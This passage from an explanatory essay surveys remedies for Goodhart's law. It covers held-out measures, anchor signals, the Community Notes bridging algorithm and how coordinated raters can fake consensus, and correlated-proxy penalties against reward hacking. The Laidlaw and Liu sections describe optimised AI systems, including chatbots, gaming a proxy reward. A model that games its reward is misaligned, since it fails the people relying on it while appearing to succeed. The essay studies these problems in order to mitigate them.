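The committee could also keep a held-out measure. Once a year, someone from outside the garden might telephone ten members and ask whom they would trust to look after their house. If the rewarded score rises but the answers show no more trust than before, something has gone wrong, even if nobody knows what. Manheim gives the example of checking repeat sales to see whether sales staff are pushing customers too hard. The people being checked must not be able to influence the check, as employees could with the customer surveys at Wells Fargo.

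A held-out measure usually becomes a target once it proves useful. Schools in England give six-year-olds a phonics check, which researchers developed to find children at risk of reading difficulties. According to Manheim, it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools. Wells Fargo's funding rate also became a target when the bank tied bonuses to it.

The measure can become misleading even if nobody is rewarded for it. Suppose the committee tries twenty changes to its meetings, none of which affects trust, and keeps the one followed by the best telephone answers. If chance alone moves the result with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the twenty will seem to have raised trust by about 9 points. The committee has selected for error, as the woman did when she ranked club members by their contacts. To find out whether the change worked, it needs new answers that it didn't use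 to choose the change.

### Learning the weights from one trusted signal

A reserve measure can expose a bad score, but somebody still has to build a better one. Facebook chose its weights partly by trial and error. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) instead inferred what each kind of behaviour meant from one signal they felt sure about, which they call an *anchor*. Their anchor was a click on "See less often", an option on the notifications Twitter sent to draw people's attention to posts. They assumed that nobody clicked it on a notification they valued.

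A rare click can help interpret other behaviour. In a simplified example, suppose users value half their notifications and click "See less often" only on the others, 4% of the time. If they click it on 0.4% of the notifications they reply to, then about a tenth of those were unwanted, compared with half of all notifications.

The full method needs three assumptions. The click must carry information about value whatever else the user did, it must not cause other behaviour, and once someone has clicked, the steps that led to the click must give no further information about whether they valued the notification. The method must also allow for the fact that people often open a notification before deciding they don't want more like it. When Milli and colleagues left this out, opening a notification appeared to lower the chance that the user valued it from 50% to 32%. With the correction, opening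 it raised the chance to 65%. A reply raised it to 93%, and staying on the post for more than twelve seconds raised it to 95%.

To make the correction, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They also revised the model because its results looked wrong, and their main evidence for the revised model was that its results looked sensible. They did not compare the estimates with a survey of what users valued.

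The figure for replies is especially doubtful. Someone who enjoys arguing with strangers may reply angrily every day and never ask to see less, so the method would count the quarrel as valuable. Milli and colleagues similarly rejected "favourite" as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a post or end a conversation. An anchor can correct badly chosen weights, and developers can re-estimate the weights as behaviour changes, but both work only while the anchor keeps its meaning.

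### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, relies on a judgement that is harder to obtain than a click. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm explains each rating as

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

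X's Community Notes algorithm works out people's positions from their past ratings, and the positions usually correspond to political leanings. X shows a note only if its estimated helpfulness is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

If 80 raters at position −0.5 call a note helpful and 20 raters at +0.5 call it unhelpful, the note would win a vote by 80% to 20%. The algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings and takes the line's height midway between the two camps, which is 0.5 however many people each camp has. Subtracting an overall average of 0.17 leaves a score of 0.33, so X would not show the note. If the other 20 raters had also called it helpful, it would have scored 0.83. The real algorithm also shrinks its estimates, so actual scores would be lower.

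Community Notes on X requires agreement between people who usually disagree before it shows a note, which stops a large camp from winning by numbers alone. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of ratings up to January 2025 were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes qualified to appear. It also reports that a coordinated group could fake agreement by making its own accounts look like people who usually disagree. In a test on past data, up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The test covered only the core formula, without X's other safeguards or the further ratings that a newly visible note attracts.

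X has since added a check that works like a held-out sample. X recalculates each note's score using only ratings it asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. A group trying to manipulate a score can no longer rely on accounts that choose what to rate. If X asked one contributor in a hundred, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts. That estimate comes from a cost model, and four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

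Strict rules also keep out good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were helpful. When honest raters each rated only some of the notes, as they do in practice, more than 40% of the helpful notes usually went unpublished. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, only 1.3% went unpublished. Dishonest raters could block at least 90% of the helpful notes with a particular slant if they made up 5% to 19% of all raters, depending on how the others behaved. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) tested a revised formula against this kind of attack. The revised formula reduced how far the targeted notes' scores moved by 8.2% to 38.8%, so the attacks still had most of their effect.

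According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension of disagreement for now, to avoid fitting noise in the data. Two camps that disagree about politics may still share a false belief about something else. Likewise, if the garden committee had split into factions over pesticides, praise for the treasurer from both factions would be better evidence than praise from her friends, but a dishonest treasurer who charmed everybody would still pass this test.

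### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A measure that remains imperfect may still be safe if nobody pushes it too far. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a proxy because it follows the goal under behaviour they already know. They define a *correlated proxy* as a measure whose correlation with the goal, *r*, is positive across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. The base policy might be ordinary human driving. Reward hacking then means that a system optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy did. They prove that

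gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

The formula measures both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has moved. It is calculated by squaring the new share of each kind of behaviour, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1.

Suppose the woman from the opening example used to spend 10% of her free evenings at parties and 90% with friends, and now splits them equally. Then χ² is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 − 1 = 1.78. Suppose also that the number of contacts she made in an evening had a correlation of 0.8 with how close it brought her to someone, and that her average evening now brings one standard deviation more contacts. If parties and evenings with friends are each much as they were, closeness must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation were 0.5, the formula would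 allow closeness to fall by as much as 0.31 standard deviations. If she takes up something she has never done before, χ² is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues' method therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. The penalty mainly addresses the extremal effect, where high scores come from unfamiliar behaviour. The table shows performance on the true objective in five tasks, each on its own scale. Higher numbers are better, so −1 is better than −2.

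| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Chatbot developers already penalise a new model for departing from the original, but they usually compare the actions the models choose, not the situations that result. This penalty can be too weak when small changes accumulate. For example, slightly smaller doses of insulin can lead to dangerous blood sugar levels, and penalising only the change in doses did not improve on the base policy.

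These results are for the best penalty strength on each task, which the researchers found by checking the true objective. A developer who could routinely check the true objective would hardly need a proxy. The theorem also limits harm relative to the starting point but doesn't guarantee improvement, so a lonely man who stays close to his present habits may stay lonely.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every possible goal with the same correlation to the proxy and train the system to do as well as possible on whichever goal it serves worst. In the woman's case, with a correlation of 0.8, their formula guarantees a gain of 0.27, compared with 0.25 under the earlier one. As expected from this training, their systems had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They also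 stayed competitive on the true objective.

Preparing for every possible goal can make a system too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that assumes the goal is a weighted sum of known components with unknown weights. A designer can use it to find the weights that make the system's behaviour look worst, and so see where the proxy is weak. But its advantage shrank when the goal included components that weren't on the list. Both versions also need an estimate of the correlation, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose it. Behaviour that the base policy never shows remains a problem, because the worst case there has no limit.

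### Enough instead of more

People can limit the pressure on a measure simply by setting a threshold, much as early stopping and constrained training limit how far a machine learning model optimizes. Manheim suggests that sales staff with a fixed target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers than staff who earn more for every sale. Once they reach the target, they can attend to things that nobody measures.

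A threshold puts the most pressure on those who are just short of it. Suppose the charity renews the garden's grant if 80 of 100 borrowed tools come back on time. A false entry would secure the whole grant if 79 were returned on time, but would make no difference if 90 were. A limit can also turn into a target. Manheim cites the rules on how many hours airline crews may work, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible. Crews may now be more overworked than before anyone recorded their hours. A threshold also gives nobody a reason to exceed it, so it suits goals where doing more would add little.

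### When people cannot improve the real thing

Many managers would say these remedies treat staff as cheats and overlook why they cheat. Commoncog's *Goodhart's Law Isn't as Useful as You Might Think* argues that the law describes a problem without helping anyone solve it. It recommends instead a list by Brian Joiner, an expert on quality control, of three things people can do under pressure to hit a number: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. A factory that holds back goods from a good month to cover a bad one distorts the system, and one that counts old stock a second time distorts the data. People tend to distort the system or the data when they have no time or freedom to improve the work itself.

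The essay's main example is Amazon, whose leaders review 400 to 500 measures every week. They distinguish results, such as sales, from the inputs that staff can control. One early input was the number of new product pages. Teams added thousands of products, which raised storage costs but not sales. Amazon changed the measure to page views, then to the share of views where the product was in stock, and finally to the share where it was also ready for two-day delivery. A finance team with no stake in the results certified the figures. The account comes from a book by two former Amazon executives, so it may flatter the company.

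The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* treats gaming as a unit's way of getting round micromanagement. It recommends agreeing on the output and the resources, then leaving people to decide how to do the work. Output targets can still be gamed, as they were in Soviet nail factories, although the post holds that measures of this kind are not subject to Goodhart's law. The agreed output has to be what the customer wants, which is hard to ensure when the output is trust.

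The objection fits Wells Fargo well, since bankers under pressure to sell couldn't make customers need another account. It fits the freelance market less well, since no manager set a target there and ratings rose largely because employers were kind. It is also easier to act on in a business like Amazon, which could compare product pages with sales within weeks, than in friendship, which has no sales figures. Commoncog says that its ideas probably won't work for broad social policy. A reader in Commoncog's forum adds that every measure eventually stops informing decisions, so organisations should expect to keep replacing them.

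Before tying the garden's grant to trust, the charity should ask whether the coordinator has the time, money and authority to build it. If he can't run a work day or change the rules of the shed, he can do little except make the records look better.

### Dropping the score

Manheim would drop a score when the harm from bad incentives exceeds the benefit of better motivation, and is especially wary of scores where people already care about the work. Manheim cites research on civil servants in which autonomy worked better than close monitoring. Instead of basing bonuses on the numbers, a manager can use them as feedback to find out who is doing well and ask those people to help the ones who are struggling.

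People judging work can notice things that a count misses. Programmers who rate one another's work will notice hasty code that would still add to a count of finished tasks. But people can game judgement too, by flattering the judges or looking busy, and colleagues competing for a fixed pot of money have a reason to disparage each other. Judges also have their own prejudices, much as some players in the Harvard trust game seem to have been less generous to partners of a different race. A newcomer whom a committee dislikes may be better off with a crude rule that she can read and challenge.

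Manheim suggests combining the two, which lets each check the other. The garden committee could ask two members from different factions to talk to their neighbours separately and write down what they hear before comparing notes, with the lending records at hand. It could then send the charity a page of description instead of a score. The charity would have to decide how much of it to believe, since the committee wants the grant as much as the coordinator does.
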